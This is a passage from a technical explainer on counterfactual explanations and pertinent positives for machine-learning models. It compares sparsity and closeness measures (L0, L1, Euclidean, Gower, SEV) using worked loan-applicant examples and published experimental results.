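The Gower distance, proposed by John Gower in 1971, combines this flat penalty with numerical changes divided by the range. A change of category then adds as much to the score as moving a numerical feature from the lowest value in the data to the highest. The equivalent numerical change depends on the divisor. For the nine applicants without the outlier, moving from renting to owning adds as much as a raise of £20,000 if the score uses the range, £6,200 if it uses the standard deviation and £4,000 if it uses the MAD. With the outlier, the first two figures rise to £380,000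 and £124,000.

The Gower distance gives categorical features more influence than numerical ones. Van de Velden and colleagues calculate that two random cases differ by 0.5 on average on a feature with two equally common categories, and by 0.8 on a feature with five. For the three numerical distributions described earlier, the average difference under range scaling was between 0.09 and 0.33. A search that minimises the Gower distance will therefore tend to change numerical features rather than categorical ones.

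*CERTIFAI* calculates a separate distance for each kind of feature and weights it by that kind's share of the features. With eight categorical features and two numerical ones, the categorical distance gets four times the weight. Van de Velden and colleagues instead divide every feature, categorical or numerical, by the average distance between two cases on that feature. A change of category then counts as 2 if there are two equally common categories and as 1.25 if there are five. This makes the features contribute equally on average, but it penalises rare categories even more than dividing by the standard deviation does. A change of race in the law-school data would count as 8.9, more than four times as much as with an even split.

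A flat cost also treats all categories of a feature as equally far apart. Van de Velden and colleagues give the example of colours, where purple is arguably closer to blue than yellow is. For education, a flat cost makes moving from a school certificate to a doctorate no harder than moving from a bachelor's degree to a master's, and losing a degree as hard as gaining one. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) avoids this symmetry with costs that depend on the feature and the direction of the change.

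Some features are partly numerical and partly categorical. Russell describes one in credit data released by the scoring company FICO, the number of months since an applicant last fell behind on payments. Negative values are codes. For example, −7 can mean that the applicant has never fallen behind, and −9 can mean that there is no record. In a plain L1 sum, an applicant who fell behind 3 months ago is 10 away from one who never has, but 80 away from one who fell behind 83 months ago. Russell's method splits such a feature into one numerical column and a yes/no column for each code, and gives each column its own weight.

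## How few changes and small changes trade off in counterfactuals

Amgoud and Cooper observe that some methods for finding the closest counterfactual minimise the set of features that change, while others accept changes to many features as long as the total distance stays small. The two approaches often give the same answer, because the counterfactual with the lowest L1 score also tends to change few features. They give different answers when the feature whose change adds least to the L1 score can't change far enough by itself to alter the prediction.

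### Why minimising L1 changes few features

Applicant R's total has to rise by 2.5 to get the loan. Income has the largest weight in the bank's formula, so each unit of L1 adds at most 2 to the total, and only if it all goes into income. The lowest L1 score that gets R the loan is therefore 1.25, and the only counterfactual with that score changes income alone, by raising it.

Other distances give other answers:

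| What the search minimises | Rise in income, savings, years, credit history | L0 | L1 | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.25, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Largest single change | 0.56 each | 4 | 2.22 | 1.11 |

Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones, so the Euclidean optimum spreads the change over every feature that helps, in proportion to its weight in the bank's formula. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) chooses the Euclidean distance to encourage small changes across all features, and recommends L1 for sparser changes.

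The difference has a geometric explanation. The inputs within a given L1 distance of R form an L1 ball, which is a square standing on one corner when there are two features and an octahedron when there are three. At each corner, only one feature differs from R. As the ball grows, it eventually touches the boundary between rejection and approval. For a linear model this boundary is flat, so the ball first touches it at a corner, unless the boundary is parallel to an edge or a face. A Euclidean ball has no corners, so it usually first touches the boundary at a point where every feature that affects the decision has changed.

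When the boundary is parallel to an edge or a face, several counterfactuals tie. Suppose R could change only savings and years in the job, which have equal weights. Raising either by 2.5 would be enough, as would raising both by 1.25, and all three options have an L1 score of 2.5. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) points out that a linear model always has an L1 optimum that changes only one feature, but that a search may not return it when there are ties.

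The same result follows from linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear conditions. An absolute value is not linear, so Russell splits each numerical change into a rise and a fall, neither of which may be negative. The L1 score is then the weighted sum of all the rises and falls. If the only other condition is that the total reaches 0, there is always a best solution in which just one of these variables is above zero. Each further condition, such as a limit on one feature, can allow one more variable to be above zero. With 100 features and three conditions, there is therefore a best solution that changes at most three features.

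These results do not fully carry over to models with curved boundaries. Suppose raising income by a and savings by b adds a + b + 4ab to another lender's total, and an applicant needs 2 more. Changing only one feature would require raising it by 2. Because the two features reinforce each other, raising both by 0.5 is also enough, since 0.5 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. This is the L1 optimum, with a score of 1, so minimising L1 changes both features even though changing one would work. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) states that L1 is well known to give the best counterfactual explanations. The geometry supports only the weaker claim that L1 favours sparse explanations, and it guarantees them only for linear models.

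When the boundary is curved, the nearest corner can switch from one feature to another between two almost identical people. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that under L1, similar people may get explanations that involve entirely different features, which they could regard as unfair.

### Soft thresholding

Neural networks rarely allow such a direct solution, so most methods for them improve a candidate step by step. Ordinary gradient descent tends to change every feature a little. Soft thresholding corrects this by shrinking each proposed change z towards zero by a fixed amount t, and setting it to exactly zero if it is no larger than t:

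S(z) = z − t, if z > t

S(z) = 0, if −t ≤ z ≤ t

S(z) = z + t, if z < −t

For example, suppose a search uses gradient steps to reduce the square of R's shortfall. The first step moves each feature in proportion to its weight, and a suitable step size produces the Euclidean optimum, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Shrinking with t = 0.4 then turns this into (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which changes only income.

The search then repeats the two operations, and income rises until each gradient step adds as much as the shrinking takes away. By then, the gradient step changes savings and years in the job by only half of t each, and credit history by a quarter of t, so the shrinking returns all three to zero. A penalty on the squared changes would instead shrink every change by the same proportion, making it smaller but never zero.

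Shrinking also limits income, which stops at 0.625 in this example, and the bank still rejects R. Giving validity more weight moves the stopping point towards 1.25, which is one reason these searches have to tune that weight.

Dhurandhar and colleagues use soft thresholding in their 2018 method, inside a faster version of this procedure called FISTA. From all the steps, they keep the change with the smallest penalty among those that satisfy the condition on the prediction. Their penalty, known as the elastic net, combines both kinds of distance:

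β × (sum of absolute changes) + (sum of squared changes)

The weight β determines how sparse the result is. For R, a β of 2.5 or more gives the L1 optimum, in which only income changes. With β = 1, the best change is (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which has an L0 score of 3 and an L1 score of 1.5. A method with an L1 term can therefore still change more features than necessary.

### When the two scores disagree

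Raising income by 1.25 gives R the lowest possible score on both L0 and L1, so up to this point there has been nothing to trade. But suppose R can raise income by at most 1. That adds 2 to the total, and another 0.5 has to come from somewhere else. The last two columns of the table show a combined score, a × L0 + L1, for two values of a:

| Change to R | L0 | L1 | Combined, a = 0.5 | Combined, a = 2 |
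|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings up by 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Income up by 1, savings by 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Income up by 1, savings and years by 0.25 each | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Euclidean optimum | 4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 9.8 |

Raising savings alone changes the fewest features, and raising income and savings together has the lowest L1 score. Both options are undominated, or Pareto optimal, meaning that no other valid option is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The last two rows of the table are dominated, because raising income by 1 and savings by 0.5 changes fewer features than either of them and has an L1 score no higher than theirs.

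Years in the job could replace savings in the first two rows without changing the scores. The third row splits the last 0.5 between the two features, and its L1 score is still 1.5. A search that minimises only L1 could return this split, even though changing the extra feature doesn't lower L1. Giving L0 even a tiny weight would rule it out.

### Weighted sums

In *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2022) minimise the combined score in the table. They justify the L1 term by assuming that the effort of changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change and that these efforts add up. They include the L0 term because people can reasonably work on only a limited number of features at once, even if changing fewer features makes the total change larger.

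For R, raising savings alone scores a + 2.5, and raising both income and savings scores 2a + 1.5. The two scores are equal at a = 1. The search changes both features when a is smaller than 1 and only savings when it is larger. The weight a is how much extra L1 is worth accepting to change one fewer feature. At a = 1, that is one standard deviation of change. Rescaling the features alters what a given weight means.

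Papers rarely state how much distance one changed feature is worth, and it can be hard to work out. Isa, Boukari and Aliyu (2026), in *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, give closeness a weight of 0.3 and sparsity a similar weight of 0.2. But they divide the number of changed features by 62, the total number of features in the model, and the Euclidean distance by the square root of 62. Changing one fewer feature therefore improves the score by 0.2 / 62 = 0.0032, as much as reducing the distance by about 0.08. The typical distance in their results is about ten times that.

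Some methods multiply the separate rewards instead of adding them. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies rewards for validity, closeness, plausibility and sparsity, each raised to an exponent that sets its weight. A candidate that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall, however well it does on the others. The exponents still have to be chosen, and they are no easier to interpret than the weights in a sum.

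A weighted sum, L1 + a × L0, can also miss reasonable options. Suppose three undominated counterfactuals change one, two and three features and have L1 scores of 2.5, 2.1 and 1.5. The two-feature counterfactual has a lower sum than the one-feature counterfactual only if a is below 0.4, and a lower sum than the three-feature counterfactual only if a is above 0.6. No value of a gives it the lowest sum of the three, although a person might well prefer it as a compromise.

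### Exact search

Integer programming extends linear programming with variables restricted to whole numbers, so it can minimise L0 exactly. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, add a variable for each feature that is 1 if the feature changes and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of these variables is the L0 score. They also add a variable for each unit of the neural network that records whether the unit is active, so that the programme represents the network exactly.

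Three versions of an exact method were tested on 500 cases from each of the datasets about income, credit and reoffending, using a network with two layers of ten units. They found the nearest counterfactual for every case, to within a small tolerance, under L0, L1 and two other distances. DiCE, which uses gradient descent, found more distant counterfactuals and failed in two of the 500 income cases. On larger networks, the exact methods became slower than DiCE, and rounding errors sometimes made them fail or return a more distant counterfactual.

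An exact solver can establish whether a sparser or closer counterfactual exists, but someone still has to choose what it minimises. One option is to rank the scores. For R, minimising L0 first and then L1 gives the rise in savings alone, or the equivalent rise in years in the job. Reversing the order gives a rise in income and one other feature.

Another option is to limit the number of changed features, as Ruiz-Torrubiano does, and minimise the distance within that limit. Repeating the search with limits of one, two, three and four gives R L1 scores of 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5. These results include both undominated pairs of scores, and allowing a third feature does not lower the L1 score. Unlike a weighted sum, this procedure would also find the two-feature compromise in the example above.

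### Reporting all the undominated options

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* that weights are difficult to set in advance and that a weighted sum may arbitrarily reduce the choice to one candidate. Their method, MOC, keeps four scores separate: the distance from the desired prediction, the Gower distance from the original input, the number of changed features, and the distance from the nearest real case. It searches for the whole set of undominated counterfactuals using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates. Because mutation tends to alter every feature eventually, the algorithm also randomly resets some features to their original values. It favours candidates that differ from one another, so that people can choose which features to change.

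MOC was tested on the case of a 22-year-old woman who wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months. The model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good credit risk, and the target was at least 0.5. MOC returned 136 counterfactuals, of which 82 reached the target. All 82 shortened the loan; 86% of them also lowered the amount, and the rest left it unchanged.

The other 54 were invalid. MOC can keep such candidates because it treats distance from the desired prediction as another score to trade off, so a candidate that falls short can be undominated if it is close enough to the original. Anyone using such a set has to filter it for validity first, as Dandl and colleagues did. The remaining 82 are still too many for most applicants to read, and the researchers summarise them with plots. A bank that has to send a rejected applicant one or two explanations still needs a rule for choosing among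 them.

### Removing changes afterwards

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) presents a more thorough version of DiCE's restoring step. The method starts from any counterfactual and resets changed features to their original values one at a time, trying every sequence of resets that keeps the result valid. Among the counterfactuals in which no other changed feature can be reset without making it invalid, the method returns the one with the lowest cost.

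Resetting a feature to its original value lowers L0 by 1 and L1 by the size of the change, so a counterfactual that goes further than necessary can become both sparser and closer. Suppose a search raises R's income by 1, savings by 2.5 and years in the job by 0.5. This adds 5 to the total, twice as much as R needs. Resetting income and years leaves only the change to savings, with an L0 score of 1 and an L1 score of 2.5. Resetting savings instead leaves the changes to income and years, with an L0 score of 2 and an L1 score of 1.5. Neither result can shrink further, so choosing between them means trading sparsity against closeness. If cost means L1, the algorithm returns the option that changes two features, even though its result is described as maximally sparse.

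The Euclidean optimum has no surplus to remove, so the algorithm would return it unchanged, with an L0 score of 4.

### Two results from 2026

The results of two recent experiments seem to differ on whether sparsity and closeness conflict at all. In *ConTex*, Voets, Tercan and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals for forecasts. The original input is a series of past values, such as hourly electricity use, and a counterfactual is an altered series that would bring the forecast within a target range. Each time step counts as a feature. They measure sparsity as the share of time steps left unchanged (higher is better) and closeness as the Euclidean distance between the two series (lower is better).

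One study compared its own method, ConTex, with two simple baselines and ForecastCF, an earlier method that changes each series through repeated small adjustments. Across four datasets and four forecasting models, ConTex left the largest share of time steps unchanged in 14 of 16 comparisons, but ForecastCF's counterfactuals were closest to the original series in all 16. For one model on the electricity data, ConTex left 77% of the time steps unchanged at a distance of 20.3, while ForecastCF left 28% unchanged at a distance of 14.2.

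This comparison exaggerates the conflict, because ForecastCF also hit the target less often than ConTex in every case. In the electricity example, 76% of its forecast steps were within the target range, compared with 94% for ConTex. A series that changes too little to reach the target will be close to the original, and Voets and colleagues warn that closeness means little when validity is low.

Their tests of ConTex alone are more informative. ConTex has one component that selects the time steps to change and another that decides how much to change them. Its training penalises the sum of absolute changes and rewards concentrating the changes in a few steps. The researchers replaced the absolute changes with squared ones and kept the rest of the method:

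| Data and weights | Closeness term | Steps unchanged | Euclidean distance | Forecast steps in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN5, usual weights | absolute | 45% | 16.0 | 97% |
| NN5, usual weights | squared | 10% | 13.0 | 93% |
| NN5, high weight on closeness | absolute | 76% | 11.8 | 66% |
| NN5, high weight on closeness | squared | 7% | 5.9 | 60% |
| Tourism, usual weights | absolute | 52% | 11.1 | 76% |
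| Tourism, usual weights | squared | 28% | 5.4 | 63% |

Squared changes made the counterfactuals closer but much less sparse each time, as they did for R. This is partly a conflict between two measures of distance. ConTex minimises absolute changes, while the evaluation uses the Euclidean distance, which favours spreading the change over more steps. Voets and colleagues don't report L1 scores. A series in the NN5 data has 168 steps, so with the high weight on closeness, about 40 steps changed in the absolute version and 157 in the squared version. If the changed steps within each version had all moved by the same amount, the L1 score would be about 74 for both, so the squared version might be no closer by that measure.

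Sparsity and closeness also improved together in the two NN5 rows with absolute changes. When the researchers raised the weight on closeness and lowered the weight on sparsity, the share of unchanged steps rose from 45% to 76% and the distance fell from 16.0 to 11.8, but validity fell from 97% to 66%. Soft thresholding also links closeness with sparsity, since a heavier L1 penalty sets more changes to zero.

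The breast-cancer experiment by Isa and colleagues points the other way. They generated counterfactuals for 60 patients whom a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, had classified as benign. Their method first looks for features to change in a lattice, a structure that records which characteristics occur together in real patients. It then tries changes to the features that matter most to the model. Finally, it takes the sparsest valid candidate and resets features one by one, starting with the least important, as long as the class stays changed. They measured closeness on a scale where 1 means identical to the original, and switched off parts of the method to see what each contributed:

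| Version | Features changed | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.37 | 0.900 |
| Without the closeness term | 2.37 | 0.900 |
| Without the lattice | 3.32 | 0.876 |
| Without the resetting step and sparsity term | 5.05 | 0.849 |
| Without the lattice, resetting step and sparsity term | 7.40 | 0.831 |

Removing the closeness term made no difference because the term only helps to rank candidates during the search, and the last step starts from the sparsest valid candidate, not the one with the best combined score. Resetting features then improves both sparsity and closeness. ConTex doesn't reset changes afterwards, so the closeness term directly affects its result.

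Isa and colleagues conclude that closeness results from searching for sparse counterfactuals and is not a separate aim, but their comparison with NICE counts against this as a general rule. NICE changed 11.87 features on average, five times as many as their method, and had the same closeness score of 0.900. The fewer changes their method made must therefore have been larger. The researchers also switched off the resetting step together with the sparsity term, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the sparsity comes from resetting alone.

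## Scoring pertinent positives for sparsity and closeness

A pertinent positive should switch off as many features as possible and keep the others near their original values. Artelt and Hammer score sparsity by the number of features switched off (higher is better) and closeness by the L1 sum over the kept features (lower is better).

Applicant A has an income of 1, savings of 1.5, 0.5 for years in the job and 1 for credit history. An applicant who is average on everything has a total of −1, so A's kept features have to add at least 1 to the total for the bank to approve the loan. There are several ways to do this:

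| What A keeps | Sparsity | Closeness, kept features only | Sum over all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Income at 1, savings at 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Income at 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Income at 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Summing over all features would rank the unchanged original first, as the last column shows. The sum over kept features is 0 in the first three rows, so their ranking depends only on sparsity. The sum is above 0 only in the last row, where income is half its actual value.

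Because closeness leaves out switched-off features, switching a feature off can improve the score even though it moves that feature further from its original value. Suppose a pertinent positive keeps income at 0.5 and savings at 0.1. Savings is 1.4 below its original value, so closeness is 0.5 + 1.4 = 1.9. Lowering savings to 0 removes its term and improves closeness to 0.5. Comparing the closeness of two pertinent positives is therefore only fair if they keep the same features, or at least the same number of them.

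### Shrinking the kept values

The 2018 method of Dhurandhar and colleagues applies the elastic net penalty, with its weight β, to the kept values. Other terms preserve the class and, optionally, make the result look realistic, but none penalizes distance from the original values. A kept feature therefore tends to end up as small as the prediction allows.

For A, a β of 1 or more leaves income at 0.5 and switches off the other three features. With β = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, the penalty is smallest when all four features are kept at a fraction of their original values: 0.34 for income, 0.15 each for savings and years in the job, and 0.05 for credit history. This gives a sparsity of 0 and a closeness of 3.3, both poor scores. But the researchers chose that β for other data, and its effect depends on the scale of the features. They did not report either score for their own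 results.

The 2019 version by Dhurandhar and colleagues also shrinks values towards the baseline, but it treats the shrunken values as part of the explanation. They explain a rejected application from German Credit by saying that the model would still have rejected it if the person had needed no co-applicant and had less credit card debt. Similarly, an income of 0.5 for A means that the bank would approve someone with only half of A's advantage in income and average values for everything else. This helps locate the bank's threshold for approval. Artelt and Hammer object that values far from the original contradict the idea of a pertinent positive, which should identify what was sufficient in this particular case.

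### The two-phase algorithm

Artelt and Hammer want both sparsity and closeness, but minimising the number of kept features and their deviations together is a difficult, non-convex problem, and the two aims partly conflict. They therefore address them one at a time.

Phase one minimizes the input's sum of absolute values while keeping the original class. Each unit of income adds 2 to A's total, more than a unit of any other feature, so the smallest input that adds 1 has an income of 0.5 and 0 for everything else. This input has a sparsity of 3 and a closeness of 0.5.

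Phase two holds the switched-off features at their baselines and moves the kept features as close to their original values as possible without changing the predicted class. A's income can return to 1, which gives a total of 1. The bank still approves the loan, sparsity is still 3, and closeness is now 0.

This works well for A, but phase one uses only the original input's class, so every approved applicant gets the same result, an income of 0.5. Applicant B's income is only 0.2, and the loan depends on B's savings of 3. Phase two can't lower the income to B's 0.2, because the bank would then reject the application, so closeness stays at 0.3.

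The 2019 method would not allow this result, because it requires every value to be at least as close to the baseline as the original. Artelt and Hammer's algorithm can accommodate such limits without becoming harder to solve. With this one, phase one keeps B's income at 0.2 and adds savings of 0.6, since income adds more to the total per unit. Phase two then restores savings to 3:

| Method for B | Income | Savings | Sparsity | Closeness |
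|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both phases | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Both phases, no value further from average than the original | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Savings alone, at its original value | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The last row is the best on both scores, but neither version of the algorithm finds it. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours income because of its large weight, regardless of B's income.

The tolerance can also affect the scores. Phase two lets each switched-off feature move by up to the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 0.1, B's savings, years in the job and credit history can each rise to 0.1. These increases add 0.25 to the total, which allows income to fall to 0.375. Closeness improves from 0.3 to 0.175, and sparsity is still 3 if the count uses the same tolerance. But a quarter of what B needs for approval now comes from features that count as switched off.

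An advantage over the 2018 method is that there are no weights to tune. For linear models, both phases are linear programs, which computers solve quickly and exactly. For models with curved boundaries, Artelt and Hammer use an approximate solver, which always returns a valid pertinent positive but not necessarily the best one.

### Keeping the original values exactly

*Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (Artelt, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions of the pertinent positive. The strict version requires kept features to equal their original values, while the other only requires them to be close. In the strict version, which Artelt and Hammer had also proposed, the closeness score is always 0, so pertinent positives can be compared only by the number of features they keep.

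For a linear model, sorting finds the smallest strict pertinent positive:

1. Multiply each feature's value by its weight to get its contribution to the total. If the original class is the negative one, reverse the signs.
2. Sort the contributions from largest to smallest.
3. Keep features from the top of the list until the model returns the original class.

A's contributions are 2 for income, 1.5 for savings, and 0.5 each for years in the job and credit history, so income alone exceeds the required 1. B's contributions are 3 for savings, 0.5 each for years in the job and credit history, and 0.4 for income, so this method correctly keeps savings. The method always finds the smallest number of features because no k features can contribute more than the top k on the list, so if those aren't enough, no other set of k features is enough either.

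The smallest set isn't always unique. A's savings would also be enough without income, and the two explanations have the same scores. Sorting returns income because income leaves a larger margin.

Artelt and Hammer warn that some inputs may have no strict pertinent positive, and recommend the two-phase algorithm for these. Keeping every feature always reproduces the model's own prediction, so an input can lack a strict pertinent positive only if the class to be preserved is a different one, such as the true label of a case the model got wrong.

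The strict version can require more features. Suppose applicant C is 0.3 above average on everything, which gives a total of 0.35 and an approved loan. C's contributions are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15, so a strict pertinent positive has to keep three features and has a sparsity of 1. The two-phase algorithm returns only an income of 0.5, with a sparsity of 3 and a closeness of 0.2. It uses two fewer features by giving C a higher income than C has. Which version is better depends on the purpose of the explanation, but the strict version explains more accurately why C got the loan.

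Sorting also works for quadratic models in which each feature contributes separately, such as Gaussian naive Bayes, but not for neural networks, where the effect of one feature can depend on the others. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove that finding the smallest strict pertinent positive, which they call a "baseline sufficient reason", is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units, a common type.

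Even approximating the smallest set is hard. With n features, no efficient method can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above 0, unless P equals NP. Returning all n features already guarantees a factor of n, so the best possible guarantee under this result is barely better. The result applies to the worst case, and heuristics may still do well on real data.

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training the network to produce explanations along with its predictions. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features whose numbers exceed a threshold form the explanation. During training, the network makes a second prediction from those features alone, with the others set to their baselines. The training penalises differences between the two predictions. It also penalises the sum of the numbers, which keeps the explanation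 short.

### Results on four datasets

Artelt and Hammer tested the two-phase algorithm with three types of model, on data about iris flowers, house prices, breast tumours and wines. Logistic regression is linear, like the bank's formula. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) allows curved boundaries. Generalised learning vector quantisation (GLVQ) learns typical examples of each class and assigns an input to the class of the nearest one.

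They standardised the features and used the average as the baseline and a tolerance of 0. With three-fold cross-validation, they trained each model three times, holding out a different third of the data each time. They left out the class that the model gives to an input with every feature at its baseline, since the pertinent positives for that class would be empty. These are the average scores:

| Data (number of features) | Model | Sparsity | Closeness after phase one | Closeness after phase two |
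|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4) | Logistic regression | 3.0 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Iris (4) | QDA | 1.38 | 2.01 | 0.11 |
| Iris (4) | GLVQ | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| House prices (9) | Logistic regression | 8.0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| House prices (9) | QDA | 5.68 | 1.59 | 0.43 |
| House prices (9) | GLVQ | 8.0 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer (30) | Logistic regression | 29.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer (30) | QDA | 17.38 | 9.42 | 0.61 |
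| Breast cancer (30) | GLVQ | 29.0 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| Wine (13) | Logistic regression | 12.0 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Wine (13) | QDA | 7.7 | 3.54 | 0.45 |
| Wine (13) | GLVQ | 11.45 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Phase two improved the average closeness in ten of the twelve combinations. It did not affect sparsity, so sparsity has only one column.

With logistic regression, every pertinent positive kept a single feature. With QDA, the average ranged from 2.6 of the 4 iris features to 12.6 of the 30 breast-cancer features. Minimising a sum of absolute values may no longer favour a single feature when the boundary is curved, or the approximate solver may have missed sparser solutions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers computed the smallest strict pertinent positives only for logistic regression.

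The number of kept features also affects the closeness score. After phase one, the breast-cancer score is more than ten times higher for QDA (9.42) than for logistic regression (0.89). QDA keeps about 12.6 features, which differ by an average of 0.75 standard deviations each, less than the 0.89 for the single feature kept with logistic regression. Artelt and Hammer attribute the large variation in the QDA results for this dataset to outliers.

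Phase two brought no gain for breast cancer with logistic regression or GLVQ. Artelt and Hammer suspect poorly chosen model settings, since they used the same ones for all datasets. The algorithm could also be responsible. If phase one keeps a feature whose original value is too low to preserve the class, phase two can't restore that value, as happened with B's income. But this would have to happen in nearly every case to explain why the averages did not improve at all. A solver failure in phase two would also produce this result.

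Better explanations existed for logistic regression. The strict pertinent positives were exactly as sparse as those from the two-phase algorithm on every dataset. For breast cancer, one feature at its original value was enough, with a closeness of 0 instead of 0.89.

For a linear model with two classes, such as those for house prices and breast cancer, phase one can always reach the class by changing one feature, as long as nothing limits the values. It would have returned one feature even for inputs like C, where the strict version needs three. Artelt and Hammer consider the equal sparsity strong evidence for their algorithm, because it matched the optimum of the strict version. However, the match is due more to the data, in which one original value was always enough, than to the algorithm.

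### The Sparse Explanation Value

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, count features in a similar way. Their Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) compares an input with a reference point, such as the average member of the population, which has to get the opposite prediction. Each feature takes either the input's value or the reference's value, with nothing in between. There are two versions:

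- SEV⁺ starts at the reference and counts how many features have to take the input's values before the model gives the input's class.
- SEV⁻ starts at the input and counts how many features have to take the reference's values before the class changes.

If the reference is the baseline, SEV⁺ is the number of features in the smallest strict pertinent positive. A low SEV⁺ is better, whereas Artelt and Hammer's sparsity should be high. SEV⁻ is the L0 score of a counterfactual whose changed features can only take the reference's values.

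Sun and colleagues describe an applicant who rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high-school education. The model rates this applicant as high risk. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree, and is rated low risk. Giving the reference the applicant's larger loan is enough to make it high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. Reducing the applicant's loan makes the applicant low risk only if their housing or education also changes, so SEV⁻ is 2.

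With the average applicant as the reference, SEV⁺ is 1 for both applicants A and B. A's income alone is enough for approval, as are B's savings. SEV⁻ is 3 for A, who would still get the loan if any two features fell to the average, but 2 for B, who would lose it if savings and years in the job both did. Sun and colleagues suggest that lenders could use SEV⁻ to see how fragile an approval is. A high SEV⁻ is reassuring for that purpose, although it also means a longer explanation.

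With p features, there are 2ᵖ combinations of input and reference values, or over a million for 20 features. Sun and colleagues first search all combinations that differ from the starting point in one feature, then those that differ in two, and so on, stopping at the first that works. This is fast when only a few features need to differ. The median SEV⁻ search took 0.014 seconds on German Credit, where the average SEV⁻ was below 2, and 0.16 seconds on the FICO credit data, where it was about 4.

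For four types of model on German Credit, which has 20 features, the average SEV⁺ was between 1.00 and 1.10 and the average SEV⁻ between 1.29 and 1.74. Most of these models used up to 20 features, so a model can have sparse explanations without being sparse itself.

Sun and colleagues also trained models to have low SEV⁺ values by rewarding cases in which one feature is enough. A further term kept the reference from being assigned the class of interest, since every SEV⁺ would then have been zero. On census data about income, the average SEV⁺ of a logistic regression fell from 2.30 to 1.00 with almost no loss of accuracy, even though none of the model's weights were zero. A low count can therefore result from how the model was trained, so comparing the sparsity of two explanation methods requires applying both to the same model.

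### Adding distance to the Sparse Explanation Value

SEV⁺ uses original values, so its closeness score is always 0, as for any strict pertinent positive. For SEV⁻, the reference determines how far the changed features move. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) gives the example of a 21-year-old who would get a loan with a credit history of 15 years instead of 3. Only one feature changes, but the change is large, and the credit history would have had to start at age 6, when few people have credit.

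The follow-up therefore adds two criteria to the count. The reference should be close to the input, and the explanation should lie where cases of the other class are common. Closeness and sparsity conflict because distant references tend to give lower counts. If the reference is far beyond the boundary, a single feature taken from it can change the class.

In a test on the FICO data, moving the reference closer to the boundary raised the average SEV⁻ of a logistic regression from 2.76 to 4.95. The 2.76 is doubtful because the paper also states that fewer than 3% of applicants needed three or more changes and none needed six, which would make the average 2.1 at most. The average clearly rose, though, since 89% of applicants needed at least three changes after the move.

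Sun and colleagues propose several ways to choose a better reference. One groups the cases of the other class into clusters and uses the centre of the nearest cluster. Another shifts the reference slightly away from the boundary to lower the count. They show the results for one FICO applicant:

| Reference | External risk score | Satisfactory accounts | Share of credit limit in use | Features changed |
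|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the applicant) | 69 | 10 | 117% | – |
| Average of the other class | 72.65 | 21.47 | 22.39% | 3 |
| Centre of the nearest cluster | 81 | 26 | 12% | 3 |
| Shifted reference | 78 | 10 | 9% | 2 |

The shifted reference requires one fewer change than the average, but the other two features have to move further. The cluster centre moves all three features further than the average does, even though it was supposed to be closer. This can happen because the method chooses the nearest cluster using all 23 features, while the explanation changes only three of them.

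Across the datasets, clusters generally brought explanations closer to the input, and on the reoffending, hospital readmission and German Credit data they sometimes also reduced the count. However, Sun and colleagues measured closeness by the largest change to any single feature, not by L1. By their measure, an explanation that changes one feature by 1 is as close as one that changes five features by 1 each, although their L1 scores are 1 and 5.

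## Where the scores mislead for pertinent positives

### The empty explanation

Applicant R has below-average income and savings, is average on every other feature, and was rejected by the bank. The bank also rejects an applicant who is average on everything, so setting R's income and savings to the average doesn't change the decision. The resulting pertinent positive is valid and keeps no features. Its sparsity is 2, the highest possible for R, because only two features differed from the average. Its closeness is 0, because there are no kept features to add up. Both scores are the best possible, but the explanation tells R nothing about why the bank rejected the application.

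With this baseline, every rejected applicant gets the same empty explanation. Artelt and Hammer recommend giving only the pertinent negative in such cases, which for R would be the 1.25 raise in income. They also suggest forcing some features to keep their original values, or limiting how many the method may switch off. The explanation is then no longer empty, but its content depends partly on the user's constraints. Kelly and Chockler accept the empty set in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025). If a classifier gives a fully masked image the same class as the original, the only minimal explanation has no pixels.

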